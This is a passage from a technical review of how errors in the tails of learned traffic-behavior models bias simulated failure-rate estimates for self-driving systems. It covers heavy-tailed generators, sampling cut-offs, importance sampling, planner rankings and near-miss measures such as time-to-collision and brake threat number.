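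Jaini and colleagues proved this for normalizing flows, models that turn noise into data by an invertible function. In an experiment, they also trained a common type, Real-NVP, on a target with a tail coefficient of 0.81, where larger means heavier. The noise had a coefficient of 0.15, and so did the trained model's output. *Fat-Tailed Variational Inference with Anisotropic Tail Adaptive Flows* (2022) extends the theory from the class of tail to how heavy it is. It also shows that if the noise has the same tail in every direction, the output does too.

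The result also holds for other generative models. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns random noise into samples, to reduce a measure of how far its output differs from real data. *Pareto GAN* (Huster, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) proved that the generator's output is either bounded or has Gaussian tails if the noise is Gaussian, and is always bounded if the noise is uniform. In the paper's experiment, a GAN with uniform noise was trained on a very heavy-tailed mixture of two Cauchy distributions, and all its samples fell between −15 and 15. *A VAE Approach to Sample Multivariate Extremes* (Lafon, Naveau and Fablet, 2023) proved the corresponding result for the standard variational autoencoder (VAE), which draws a hidden variable from a Gaussian and then draws the data from a second Gaussian that depends on that variable.

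#### How much the theorem matters for driving

The theorem is about arbitrarily large values, but tires cannot decelerate a car at much more than about 10 m/s². The true distribution of braking therefore ends at a finite value and is light-tailed, so a Lipschitz network could in principle match it exactly.

In practice, what matters is how fast the probability falls between ordinary braking and the physical maximum. The Laplace and Gaussian distributions are both light-tailed in the theorem's sense, but in the data of Chen and colleagues the Laplace was wrong by a factor of 12 to 27 and the Gaussian by a factor of tens of thousands. Over a finite range, a network can produce whatever slopes are needed, but it has to learn the steepest ones from the few samples in those regions. For braking, the architecture is therefore mainly a problem because data are scarce. It may matter more for quantities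 without a nearby limit, such as how long a driver looks away from the road. The problem does not arise in simulators that choose each movement from a fixed list, because they can give any movement any probability.

#### Heavy-tailed generators

The simplest remedy is to start from heavy-tailed noise. Jaini and colleagues replace the Gaussian with a Student's t distribution and learn how heavy its tail should be during training. Huster and colleagues use generalized Pareto noise and estimate its shape parameter from the data. Their model matched both the center and the tails of the Cauchy mixture.

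Heavy-tailed noise causes a new problem when several variables are extreme together. Lafon and colleagues proved that if n independent heavy-tailed inputs pass through a network with ReLU activations, the most extreme outputs line up along at most n fixed directions. In a traffic model with such a generator, the worst cases might combine high speed and late braking in only a few fixed proportions, while real emergencies combine them in many. They solve this by generating the size of an extreme event first, then using a second network to generate its direction.

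Pachebat (2026), in *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching*, changes the data and leaves the noise alone. Flow matching trains a network to move samples step by step from noise to data. Before training, Pachebat compresses each heavy-tailed variable with

φ(x) = sign(x) · log(1 + |x|),

and after generation applies the inverse function, which is exponential. If P(X > t) = t^(−1/γ), then P(φ(X) > y) is about e^(−y/γ) for large y, so a power-law tail becomes an exponential one, which is much easier for the network to learn. A standard estimate of tail heaviness decides which variables to compress.

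The tests used synthetic data with up to 100 variables and, separately, stock returns. On the heavy-tailed variables, the new method's estimate of the average of the most extreme 1% of values had a typical relative error of 20% to 27%, compared with 42% to 88% for three earlier methods. But in the heaviest-tailed setting with ten variables, 14% of its runs missed the target badly, compared with 8% for one of the earlier methods.

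Tail Annealing's improvement probably covers a wide range of values but not the most remote extremes. Huster and colleagues had already shown that exponentiating the output of a network fed Gaussian noise produces a lognormal tail, which is thinner than any power law. The same reasoning should apply to Tail Annealing if its network is Lipschitz.

None of these studies tested a traffic model. A heavy-tailed generator with no cap on braking would make the opposite error, giving some probability to decelerations that no car can reach.

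### Sampling settings that cut off unlikely actions

A trained model can assign a rare action the right probability and still never produce it, because the simulator may exclude improbable actions when it draws samples. Many simulators choose each movement from a list of possible ones, as a language model chooses the next word, and developers can restrict the choice in the same ways. Top-k sampling keeps only a fixed number of the most probable movements. Nucleus sampling keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. If that total is 99%, a hard brake in the remaining 1% cannot occur in that situation.

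Lowering the temperature makes rare actions rarer without ruling them out. The simulator raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If an action has a probability of 10⁻⁵ and a single alternative has nearly all the rest, setting τ = 0.8 lowers the rare action's probability to about 5.6 × 10⁻⁷, making it about 18 times rarer. A sequence of five such actions becomes almost two million times rarer.

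All of these settings make rare actions too rare, and importance sampling cannot recover an action whose probability has been set to zero. Developers use the settings because a network's low-probability movements include many that no driver would make, and a single one can ruin the rest of a rollout. But a cut-off also removes real emergency maneuvers. Tightening it can bring the collision rate to a realistic level without making the remaining collisions realistic.

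### Errors that accumulate over a rollout

A model is trained on situations that real drivers got into, but in a rollout it acts in situations that its own earlier actions produced. Suppose a simulated car drifts slightly too close to the edge of its lane. Real drivers are seldom there, so the recordings contain few examples of how to steer back. The model's next action is less accurate, and the car drifts further, into positions with even fewer recorded examples.

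If a simulated car never recovers from an error that takes it outside the range of the recordings, the expected time it spends there grows roughly with the square of the rollout's length. Let ε be the chance of such an error at each step. Over n steps, the expected number of steps spent outside is about εn²/2, as long as εn is small. With ε = 10⁻⁵, that is 0.03 steps in an 80-step rollout and 3.2 in an 800-step rollout. Real models sometimes recover, so the growth is usually slower, but a single-step test is still a poor guide to how a model behaves in a long simulation.

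These errors usually make simulated collisions too common, because real collisions are so rare that even a very reliable simulated driver crashes too often. At 25 miles per hour and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, a real car crashes about once in 12,000 hours. A simulated car that crashed once in 100 hours would seem stable in almost any test, but its crash rate would be 120 times too high. Current models are much worse. In the simulations that Wang and colleagues examined, a moving road user averaged roughly one collision every four and a half minutes.

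Accumulated errors can also make a model underestimate extremes. When weather models trained without strong cyclones forecast real ones, the predicted storms drifted toward ordinary intensities. Something similar may explain why the Gaussian highway simulation produced no crashes. A driver model that has learned to slow down whenever the gap shrinks corrects small random errors before they add up, and Gaussian variation almost never produces a large error.

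Developers can reduce the drift by training a model on its own rollouts, so that it learns to recover from its mistakes. But if the training penalizes every collision, the model may lose some rare behavior, as Montali and colleagues warned, and may go from colliding too often to colliding too rarely.

### Human states that the recordings leave out

Let h stand for the driver's state, such as distraction, sleepiness or a misjudged distance, which traffic recordings usually lack. A model that sees only the situation s can at best learn an average over the possible states,

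p(a | s) = Σ p(h | s) p(a | s, h),

where a is the action and the sum runs over all states h.

Such an average can misrepresent both attentive and inattentive drivers. Suppose that 98% of drivers react to a braking car after 1 second on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, and that the other 2% are looking away and react after 3.5 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. A single Gaussian fit to all of these drivers has a mean of 1.05 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.46 seconds. It predicts about three times too many reactions between 1.5 and 2 seconds, and it underestimates the probability of a reaction later than 3.5 seconds by a factor of about 150,000.

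A more flexible distribution can fit both groups, but independent draws at every step would still make long lapses too rare. A modeler could instead draw a state for each driver and keep it for several seconds or a whole trip. That requires knowing how often each state occurs and how long it lasts, and ordinary trajectory data seldom show either. A drone over a highway films each car only while it crosses one stretch of road, too briefly to tell a sleepy driver from one who habitually drifts within the lane.

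Drivers' misjudgments are also hard to model, because the model receives the measured speed of an approaching car, while a driver waiting to turn has only an impression of it. If drivers misjudge speed mainly in the dark, a model without information about light spreads their mistakes evenly over day and night. It then predicts too few dangerous turns at night and too many in daylight, even if the total is right.

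### Driver models built on attention and surprise

An alternative is to model how a driver perceives danger and decides what to do. Older models of this kind each cover one type of conflict or one aspect of behavior, such as reaction time or the effect of glances away from the road. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025), from Delft University of Technology and Waymo, presents a single model meant to cover several of these. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which people act to avoid observations they neither expect nor want.

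The simulated driver does not know the other car's exact position and speed. It estimates them from the angle the car takes up in its field of view and how fast that angle grows, and it cannot detect growth below a certain threshold. It then predicts many possible paths for the other car and gives more weight to those that follow traffic rules. Surprise accumulates when events fit the driver's current plan badly, and the driver looks for a new plan only when the total reaches a threshold. It can consider only a limited number of new plans. Moving the foot between the pedals takes another 0.2 seconds. A late reaction therefore has identifiable causes and is not just a rare draw from a distribution.

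Schumann and colleagues set the model's parameters by hand to match human behavior in two kinds of conflict. In one, which they simulated 896 times, the car ahead brakes suddenly. Reaction times grew with the initial gap, much as a meta-analysis had found for real drivers, and the simulated drivers braked harder in more urgent situations, as real drivers do. The only collisions happened at the shortest gap, half a second, where there were no human data for comparison.

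The other was an oncoming car swerving into the driver's lane, which people had faced in a driving simulator. When the car crossed steeply or only partly entered the lane, most people steered around it. When it came straight at them, most collided. The model reproduced this pattern and collided in 82% of head-on runs. When it could evaluate ten times as many plans, it collided in 52%, so part of the collision rate came from the limit on planning. The model did not reproduce how people's steering times differed between the three cases, and when the oncoming car only partly entered the lane, the model typically steered at least half a second later than people did.

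The researchers then tested the model, with the same parameters, on a third conflict, in which a car turns right into the driver's path without yielding. They report that it reproduced the main features of human behavior there too. This is a harder test than fitting more data of the same kind. It matters for rare events because limits on perception and foot movement apply in emergencies as they do in ordinary driving, so a model that includes them has some basis for extrapolation. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* provides a parallel from weather forecasting. But psychology has no equations as reliable as those for the atmosphere, and the researchers tuned this model's parameters by hand.

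The human data are also too limited to estimate probabilities well. Each version of the swerving-car test had only 21 or 22 participants, too few to measure responses that occur in 1% of drivers. All three tests begin with a conflict that the experimenters arranged. They show how drivers respond when another car brakes or swerves, but a collision rate also depends on how often that happens and how often the driver is distracted or half asleep at the time. A modeler could simulate distraction by interrupting the model's visual input, but would still need to measure how often and for how long real drivers look away.

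## How errors in the tail bias an estimated failure rate

A behavior model's error about rare behavior distorts an estimated failure rate only if that behavior makes the agent fail. The same model can therefore give a nearly correct failure rate for one agent and a rate that is wrong by a factor of thousands for another.

### The bias formula

Let p(x) be the real probability density of everything the surroundings do in one run, and let q(x) be the density under the behavior model. Let F be the set of all x that make the agent fail. The true failure probability, and the one that an unlimited number of simulated runs would give, are

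P(F) = ∫_F p(x) dx and Q(F) = ∫_F q(x) dx.

Multiply and divide the second integrand by p(x), then divide both sides by P(F):

Q(F) / P(F) = ∫_F [q(x)/p(x)] · [p(x)/P(F)] dx = E_p[q(x)/p(x) | x ∈ F].

The factor p(x)/P(F) is the distribution of x among real failures. The estimated rate divided by the true rate is therefore the average of q(x)/p(x) over real failures, and the model's accuracy on all other behavior does not affect this ratio.

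The ratio of the estimated failure rate to the true rate is an arithmetic average over the agent's real failures, so a few overproduced failures can make up for many missing ones. Suppose a model never produces the behavior behind 90% of these failures and produces the behavior behind the other 10% ten times too often. The ratio is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the estimated rate is exactly right even though the simulation leaves out most of the failures.

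The derivation assumes that every failure in the simulation could also happen in reality. If the model produces impossible failures, their probability counts toward Q(F) but not P(F).

Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, use the same idea for small errors in a model's parameter θ:

d/dθ ln Q_θ(F) = E_q[d/dθ ln q_θ(x) | x ∈ F].

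Only runs that end in failure add to the estimated failure rate. In the tail, even a small error in a parameter matters. Increasing the standard deviation of a standard Gaussian by 1% raises the probability of a value beyond 3 by about 10%, and of a value beyond 5 by about 29%.

### An agent that fails beyond 3 or beyond 5 standard deviations

Chen and colleagues fitted their power law to acceleration along the road at one German highway site, with a = 2.21 and k = −0.223. Suppose, leaving aside the objections to this law, that it is the true distribution and that the behavior model is a standard Gaussian. The fitted law has a standard deviation of about 1.06, close to the Gaussian's 1, so the two distributions differ mainly in shape.

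Suppose also that each encounter confronts the agent with one random deviation, and that the agent fails if the deviation is larger than c predicted standard deviations in either direction. The true failure probability per encounter is

δ(c) = (1 + c/2.21)^(−1/0.223) = (1 + c/2.21)^(−4.48).

For c = 3 this is 2.36^(−4.48), or about 0.021. The Gaussian gives 0.0027.

| The agent fails beyond | True probability | Modeled probability | True ÷ modeled |
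|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.046 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.0027 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.0097 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 150 |
| 5 | 0.0050 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 8,700 |
| 6 | 0.0028 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.4 million |

For an agent that fails beyond 2, the estimate is accurate enough for most purposes. If developers improve an agent so that it fails only beyond 5 rather than 3, the simulated failure rate falls 4,700-fold, but the real one falls only about 4-fold. The bias grows because each improvement removes the mildest remaining failures, whose frequency the model estimates most accurately. Widening the Gaussian to a standard deviation of 1.06 still leaves large errors, about 4.5-fold at 3 (down from 8-fold) and about 2,000-fold at 5 (down from 8,700-fold).

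Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, found the same pattern in whole trajectories from the same collection of highway recordings. They fitted a Gaussian to ten-second trajectories and counted how often test vehicles left the region that should have contained all but a share δ of them. The Gaussian was roughly valid for δ of 0.01 or more and highly inaccurate below that. Mixtures of two to four Gaussians did no better at low δ. The test favored the models because every test situation had close matches in the training data and the models were given the driver's target lane. Cheng and colleagues calculate that even a guarantee at δ = 0.001 for every ten seconds would allow a violation about every three hours.

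### Why faster sampling does not remove the bias

Suppose importance sampling draws runs from a density g that favors failures and weights each failure by q(x)/g(x). The weighted average then converges to ∫_F [q(x)/g(x)] g(x) dx = Q(F).

Multilevel splitting starts many simulated runs, copies those that come closest to failure and continues from the copies. It then multiplies the shares of runs that get from each level of danger to the next, which gives the probability of failure, again Q(F).

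Both methods greatly reduce computation. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) explains that an estimate of a tiny probability has to be accurate relative to its size, and that the number of runs needed is proportional to the variance of a single run's output divided by the square of the probability. In plain simulation, that ratio is about 1/Q(F). For the agent that fails beyond 5, a relative standard error of 10% would take about 174 million draws from the Gaussian. Drawing instead from a Gaussian centered on 5, and doubling the result to include deviations in the other direction, takes about 570.

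With 57,000 such draws, the standard error falls to 1% of the estimate and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, but the true probability in the example is 0.005. The interval accounts only for sampling error, so a narrow interval is not evidence that the behavior model is right.

Splitting converges on the same wrong answer because it accurately estimates the Gaussian's share at each threshold. Under the Gaussian, 0.27% of deviations exceed 3, 2.3% of those exceed 4, and 0.9% of those exceed 5. Under the fitted law, the shares are 2.1%, 46% and 51%.

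Researchers who use these methods generally state that their estimates hold under a particular distribution. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) evaluated a driving system 2 to 20 times faster than with plain simulation, and they describe their result as the probability of an accident "under a base distribution" of standard traffic behavior. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019), which tests the driver-assistance system OpenPilot, begins by learning such a distribution from ordinary traffic. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) describes its estimate as unbiased under a nominal distribution. But people can easily drop this qualification by quoting only the rate and its interval.

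Liu and colleagues also require the simulated traffic to match real crash rates, as well as ordinary behavior. This condition is stronger, but it still doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate, because matching human crash rates tests the model on behavior that makes human drivers crash, while the bias depends on its accuracy on behavior that makes the agent crash.

A wrong model can also misdirect the search for failures. Liu and colleagues choose which dangerous actions to make more frequent by multiplying each action's probability under the behavior model by the estimated chance that it causes a crash. If the model wrongly assigns an action a probability near zero, the action's score is also near zero, so the simulation seldom includes it. The same can happen with models of sensor error. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the search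 adds noise to the perceived position of the nearest vehicle, and one of its two methods rewards noise that is likely under the assumed model. If that model underestimates the probability of long-lasting position errors, this method will tend to avoid them.

With importance sampling, a tester can check how much the result depends on the model without running the agent again. The tester keeps the simulated runs and recomputes their weights with a different density in place of q. Testing a heavy-tailed alternative this way requires a heavy-tailed sampling distribution g from the start. In the example, the weights of the power law relative to a Gaussian centered on 5 grow without limit, so the new estimate has infinite variance.

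### How errors compound over time

A run consists of many actions, and Liu and colleagues calculate its probability by multiplying the probability of the starting situation by that of each later action. The ratio in the bias formula is then also a product:

q(x)/p(x) = [q(s₀)/p(s₀)] × Π_t [q(a_t | s_t) / p(a_t | s_t)].

If a collision requires ten successive actions and the model gives each half its true probability, it understates the probability of the sequence by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. Even a 10% error per action compounds over a longer run. At ten actions a second, an eight-second run has 80 actions, and a model that underestimates the probability of each by 10% understates the probability of the run by a factor of about 4,600.

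Errors in both directions can still bias the estimated failure rate upward. Suppose that along the paths to real failures, the model is equally likely to assign each of ten steps half or twice its true probability, independently of the others. The median path then has the right probability, but the average factor per step is (0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25. Since 1.25¹⁰ is about 9.3, the estimated failure rate is about nine times too high.

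The effect of a missing tail also depends on whether one extreme event is enough to cause a failure. Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, studied the probability that a sum of independent variables exceeds a level far above its average. If the variables have heavy tails, the sum usually exceeds that level because one of them is huge, whereas with light tails it does so because most of them are somewhat larger than usual.

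Huang and colleagues then cut off each variable's distribution at a value u, much as a modeler does by using only the values in a dataset. When the sum has to exceed its average by an amount proportional to n, the heavy-tailed estimate is reliable only if u grows faster than n. If u is below roughly n/√(log n), up to a constant, the estimate misses almost the entire probability. For light tails, growth in proportion to log n is enough.

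When a car gradually loses its safety gap through many slightly late corrections, the failure resembles the light-tailed case. A behavior model with no extreme values may still estimate the probability of this failure roughly correctly. The same model would miss most of the risk from a single very long look at a phone, which resembles the heavy-tailed case.

The bootstrap, which repeats an estimate on random resamples of the data to see how much it varies, does not reveal the problem. When Huang and colleagues tested it on heavy tails, its intervals vastly understated the uncertainty, even when the sample size approached one divided by the target probability. No resample contains a value larger than the largest one recorded. Estimating how heavy the tail is did identify these cases, so a modeler can at least use that estimate to tell when more data are needed.

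### When spurious crashes swamp the real ones

Errors in the tail can also make the estimate far too high. Suppose one agent's true crash rate is 1 per million miles and another's is 0.2, and that a simulator reproduces these crashes perfectly but adds 1,000 spurious ones per million miles. The estimated rates would be 1,001 and 1,000.2. Telling the two agents apart with 95% confidence would take about 12 billion simulated miles for each. The simulators that Wang and colleagues examined produced many more spurious collisions per mile than this.

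Spurious crashes can also affect some agents more than others. If simulated drivers follow too closely, an agent that brakes early will get hit from behind more often. With 1,100 spurious crashes instead of 1,000, the agent that is really five times safer would look 10% worse.

In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) show that changing only the surrounding traffic can change a self-driving car's collision rate in simulation sixfold. They ran the same planner, the part of the system that chooses the car's path, in eight-second simulations of difficult scenes. Its collision rate was 1.45% with their own learned traffic model, 1.53% with replayed recordings, 1.75% with an earlier learned model, 2.33% with rule-based traffic and 8.92% with a learned model that did not update its vehicles' actions frame by frame.

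A heavy-tailed model can cause overestimates too. Suppose that real deviations follow the fitted power law up to 8 standard deviations but never exceed that, because of the limits of tires and brakes. An agent that handles all deviations up to that size would never fail, but the uncapped power law would still predict a failure in about one encounter in a thousand.

An added correction can bring down the total collision rate. Chen and colleagues point out that the Michigan group's roundabout simulator reached reasonable collision rates only after a step that accepted a small fraction of the collisions its network generated. The bias formula shows that even when the total is right, the accepted collisions also have to occur in the right proportions for the agent under test.

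### When two agents change rank

Developers often care more about which of two agents is safer than about the exact failure rate. A tail error can reverse that ranking when the agents fail for different reasons. Suppose agent A fails whenever a deviation exceeds 5 standard deviations. Agent B fails beyond 3, but only when the sun shines into its camera, which happens independently in 10% of encounters. The Gaussian model, with the correct probability of sun exposure, gives estimates of 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ for A and 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ for B, so A looks about 470 times safer. Under the fitted law, the probabilities are 0.0050 for A and 0.0021 for B, so A fails more than twice as often.

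Changes of rank also occur in practice when researchers replace one traffic model with another. The nuPlan benchmark tests planners among cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, object that such cars cannot react to vehicles in adjacent lanes, and that their passive behavior can hide a planner's weaknesses and bias the rankings. Peng and colleagues tested the same planners with rule-based and with learned traffic. Their score, for which higher is better, combines collisions, time-to-collision, comfort and progress. On the harder set of scenes, the results included these:

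| Planner | Score in rule-based traffic | Score in learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| PDM-Hybrid (PDM-Closed with a learned addition) | 76.07 | 67.44 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.34 | 73.41 |
| Replay of the human driver | 68.80 | 85.85 |

PDM-Closed leads PlanTF by 15 points in rule-based traffic but trails it by 6 in learned traffic. The replayed human driver also scores below PDM-Closed in rule-based traffic and well above it in learned traffic. Rule-based cars do not respond as the real ones did, so a trajectory that was safe on the road can score badly among them. PDM-Closed plans with the Intelligent Driver Model, which the rule-based cars also follow, and this probably helps it in their traffic. Learned planners may have a similar advantage in learned traffic.

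This is evidence that the ranking depends on the traffic model, but it doesn't show that the order of the collision rates reversed. In learned traffic, PDM-Closed avoided major failures, such as severe collisions or leaving the road, in 80.88% of the hard scenes, slightly more than PlanTF's 79.41%. It also kept its lead in the combined score on randomly chosen scenes. The larger changes in the hard scenes are consistent with the traffic models differing most in unusual situations.

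### Why a small overall distance gives no useful bound

A developer might hope to limit the bias by showing that the model is close to reality overall. One common measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any event:

TV = max_A |P(A) − Q(A)|.

If the total variation distance between the true distribution P and the learned model Q is at most ε, then the true failure probability P(F) is at most Q(F) + ε. If Q(F) is 10⁻⁶ and ε is 0.01, the true probability could be anywhere from zero to just over 0.01, which is about 10,000 times the estimate. For the bound to be useful here, ε would have to be well below 10⁻⁶.

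A model can be close to the true distribution overall and still greatly understate the failure rate. Suppose the fitted power law is the true distribution, and a model matches it almost exactly up to 5 standard deviations but has only the Gaussian's probability beyond that point. The model's total variation distance from the truth is about 0.005, yet it understates the failure probability 8,700-fold for the agent that fails beyond 5 standard deviations.

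*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) uses simulated runs to bound a robot's real probability of failure, allowing for a gap between simulation and reality. The method scores each run with a cost and assumes that the cumulative distributions of simulated and real costs differ by at most α. The paper notes that choosing α may be difficult. No valid bound of this kind can be lower than α, so the method suits a robot that may fail once in a hundred runs better than a car that may fail once in a million.

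Bounds based on the KL divergence run into a related limit. Dupuis and colleagues show that their upper bound on the true failure probability is informative only if

D(P, Q) < −ln Q(F).

For Q(F) = 10⁻⁶, the right-hand side is 13.8 nats. The divergences of independent steps add up, and the Gaussian in the study by Chen and colleagues had an average divergence of 0.423 per prediction. If one vehicle draws a new acceleration every 0.2 seconds for eight seconds, the total is about 17 nats. This exceeds the right-hand side, so the bound guarantees only that the failure probability is at most 1. When the true distribution has a heavy tail and the model is Gaussian, the bound fails even for a single step, because the Rényi divergences it relies on are infinite.

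If the density ratio p(x)/q(x) is at most c for every x in F, then P(F) is at most c·Q(F), however rare F is. Dupuis and colleagues give a version of this bound and call it less sharp, since it uses the largest ratio over all outcomes. The bound is hard to apply in practice because c must hold even for failure-causing behavior that may appear in no recording.

### When the bias is harmless

The bias may cancel when a developer compares two versions of an agent. Let F₁ and F₂ be the sets of behavior that make the old and new versions fail. Dividing the estimated improvement by the true one gives

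[Q(F₁)/Q(F₂)] ÷ [P(F₁)/P(F₂)] = E_p[q/p | F₁] ÷ E_p[q/p | F₂].

The estimated improvement is right if the average of q/p is the same over both versions' failures. Sharing a failure mode doesn't guarantee this. The agents that fail beyond 3 and beyond 5 both fail because of large deviations, yet the estimated improvement is about 1,100 times too large. If a software fix prevented half of the failures at every level of severity, the true and modeled rates would both fall by half, so the errors would cancel.

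Ranking two versions correctly is easier than estimating how much their failure rates differ. If the new version fails only in situations where the old one also failed, its failure set F₂ lies inside the old version's failure set F₁, so F₂ has no higher probability than F₁ under any behavior model. Apart from sampling error, the simulation will not rank the new version as worse, but its estimate of the improvement may be far off.

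A new release often fixes some failures and introduces others, so neither version's set of failures contains the other's. A tester can check for new failures by running both versions on the same simulated situations with the same random draws. If only the new version fails in any run, its failures are not a subset of the old version's. Finding no such run is weaker evidence that they are a subset, because the new failures may require behavior that the model hardly ever produces.

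The nuPlan-R results for PDM-Closed and PDM-Hybrid are consistent with this reasoning. PDM-Hybrid builds on PDM-Closed, and the two kept their order on both the hard and the random scenes when the traffic model changed. But PDM-Hybrid's lead on the hard scenes shrank from 0.88 points to 0.11.

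## Near misses: how closeness to a collision is measured, and whether collisions share their causes

To extrapolate from near misses, engineers need a number for how close each encounter came to a collision. They compute this number, called a surrogate safety measure, from the road users' movements. The accuracy of the extrapolation also depends on whether near misses and collisions have similar causes.

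### From roadside observers to automatic measurement

Traffic engineers have counted near misses since the late 1960s, when researchers at General Motors recorded how often drivers at intersections braked or swerved to avoid one another, and called each such event a traffic conflict. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) quotes a definition from 1977, under which road users are in conflict when they come so close that they risk colliding unless one of them changes speed or direction.

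Early counts of near misses relied on observers' judgment of what was dangerous. In 1972 John Hayward proposed using the time-to-collision (TTC), the time until two vehicles collide if both keep their present speed and course. In 1978 Brian Allen, Tom Shin and Peter Cooper analyzed conflicts with measures that included the post-encroachment time (PET), the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving at it. Engineers designing automatic brakes later introduced the brake threat number (BTN), the braking needed to avoid a collision divided by the braking available, to decide when the system should step in.

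In 1987, Christer Hydén of Lund University put near misses and collisions on a single scale. *Are collision and crossing course surrogate safety indicators transferable* (Borsos, Farah and colleagues, 2020) describes the scale as a pyramid, with undisturbed passages at the bottom, then potential, slight and serious conflicts, and collisions at the top. *Estimating Crash Risk Using Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (Guo, 2010) gives the numbers for such a pyramid from the 100-Car study, in which volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras and sensors. The study recorded 8,295 incidents, 761 near-crashes and 69 crashes.

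The shape of the pyramid varies from place to place. Borsos and colleagues describe a 1998 study by Svensson of pedestrians and vehicles at intersections, which suggested a diamond, since encounters of moderate severity at a given site can outnumber both milder and more serious ones. A count of mild encounters is then a poor guide to the number of severe ones, and the ratio between severity levels at one intersection may not hold at another.

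Software now does much of the observers' work. *AgenticConflictLens* (2026), for example, is about finding conflicts in long traffic videos. In *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, Salah, Li and Wang (2026) review systems that extract each road user's path from cameras, drones or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). They warn that a system can do well on standard detection tests but still produce paths too unstable for finding conflicts, for instance because it confuses two vehicles after one has blocked the other from view.

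A small error in closing speed changes TTC most when that speed is low. A car 20 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s has a TTC of 2 seconds, and an error of 1 m/s changes this to 1.8 or 2.2 seconds. A car 4 m behind and closing at 2 m/s also has a TTC of 2 seconds, but the same error changes it to 1.3 or 4 seconds. *HERMES* (2026), a study of conflict prediction at intersections, cites a finding that automatically derived PET was generally more robust than TTC, though both were less reliable than values computed from accurate trajectories. PET may be more robust because it requires only two times and no predicted motion.

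### Formulas

Let d be the gap between a car and the vehicle ahead, and Δv the closing speed, meaning the follower's speed minus the leader's. As long as the follower is faster,

TTC = d / Δv.

If the closing speed is growing at a rate Δa, the TTC is the smallest positive solution t of d − Δv·t − Δa·t²/2 = 0. Åsljung's 2017 thesis, *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, gives this formula.

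Crossing paths require a two-dimensional TTC. Let A(t) and B(t) be the areas that two road users would cover at time t if both kept their present velocities. The TTC is the first moment at which these areas overlap:

TTC₂D = min { t ≥ 0 : A(t) ∩ B(t) ≠ ∅ }.

If the areas never overlap, the road users are not on a collision course and the TTC has no value. PET still has one. If the first road user leaves the area where the paths cross at time t₁ and the second arrives there at time t₂, then

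PET = t₂ − t₁.

Required deceleration is the constant braking that brings the closing speed to zero just as the gap reaches zero. If the leader keeps its speed, the two conditions are Δv = a·t and d = Δv·t − a·t²/2, and eliminating t gives

a_req = Δv² / (2d).

If the leader is braking too, and does not stop before the speeds match, its deceleration comes on top. de Gelder, Adjenughwure and colleagues (2023), in *PRISMA*, point out that required deceleration does not measure risk unless one compares it with the braking capacity. BTN makes that comparison:

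BTN = a_req / a_max = Δv² / (2·d·a_max),

where a_max is the braking available. Above 1, braking alone cannot prevent the collision.

### Two scenes that TTC and BTN rank differently

Suppose a car is 20 m behind another, is closing at 10 m/s, and can brake at up to 8 m/s². Its TTC is 20/10 = 2 seconds. The required deceleration is 10²/(2 × 20) = 2.5 m/s², so the BTN is 2.5/8, or about 0.31. In a second scene, on a highway, the gap is 60 m and the closing speed is 25 m/s.

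| | First scene | Highway scene |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 20 m | 60 m |
| Closing speed | 10 m/s | 25 m/s |
| TTC | 2.0 s | 2.4 s |
| Required deceleration | 2.5 m/s² | 5.2 m/s² |
| BTN | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Time left to start full braking | 1.4 s | 0.8 s |

By TTC the first scene is more dangerous, but by BTN the highway scene is. The last row supports BTN. Substituting d = Δv·TTC into the formula gives BTN = Δv/(2·a_max·TTC), which reaches 1 when TTC falls to Δv/(2·a_max). That happens 0.6 seconds before impact at a closing speed of 10 m/s and 1.6 seconds before impact at 25 m/s, so the highway driver has less time to react despite the longer TTC.

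BTN leaves out steering. Moving 2 m sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds at any closing speed. In the highway scene, a driver with a free lane alongside could still avoid a collision by swerving for about 0.7 seconds after braking could no longer prevent it. In the first scene, braking can still prevent a collision after it is too late to swerve.

### What extrapolation requires of a measure

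According to Åsljung, a near-miss measure must show closeness to a collision continuously, have a definite value at which a collision happens or becomes unavoidable, and give values that are comparable between situations.

| Measure | Continuous? | Value at a collision | Comparable between situations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC, following | Yes, in the form 1/TTC | 0 s | No, the point of no return depends on closing speed |
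| TTC, two-dimensional | No, it vanishes when the paths just miss | 0 s | No, for the same reason |
| PET | Yes, but hard braking can raise it | 0 s | No, it depends on the kind of road user |
| Required deceleration | Yes | None fixed, it depends on brakes and road | Only with equal braking capacity |
| BTN | Yes | 1, where braking can no longer prevent it | Largely, for conflicts with a vehicle ahead |

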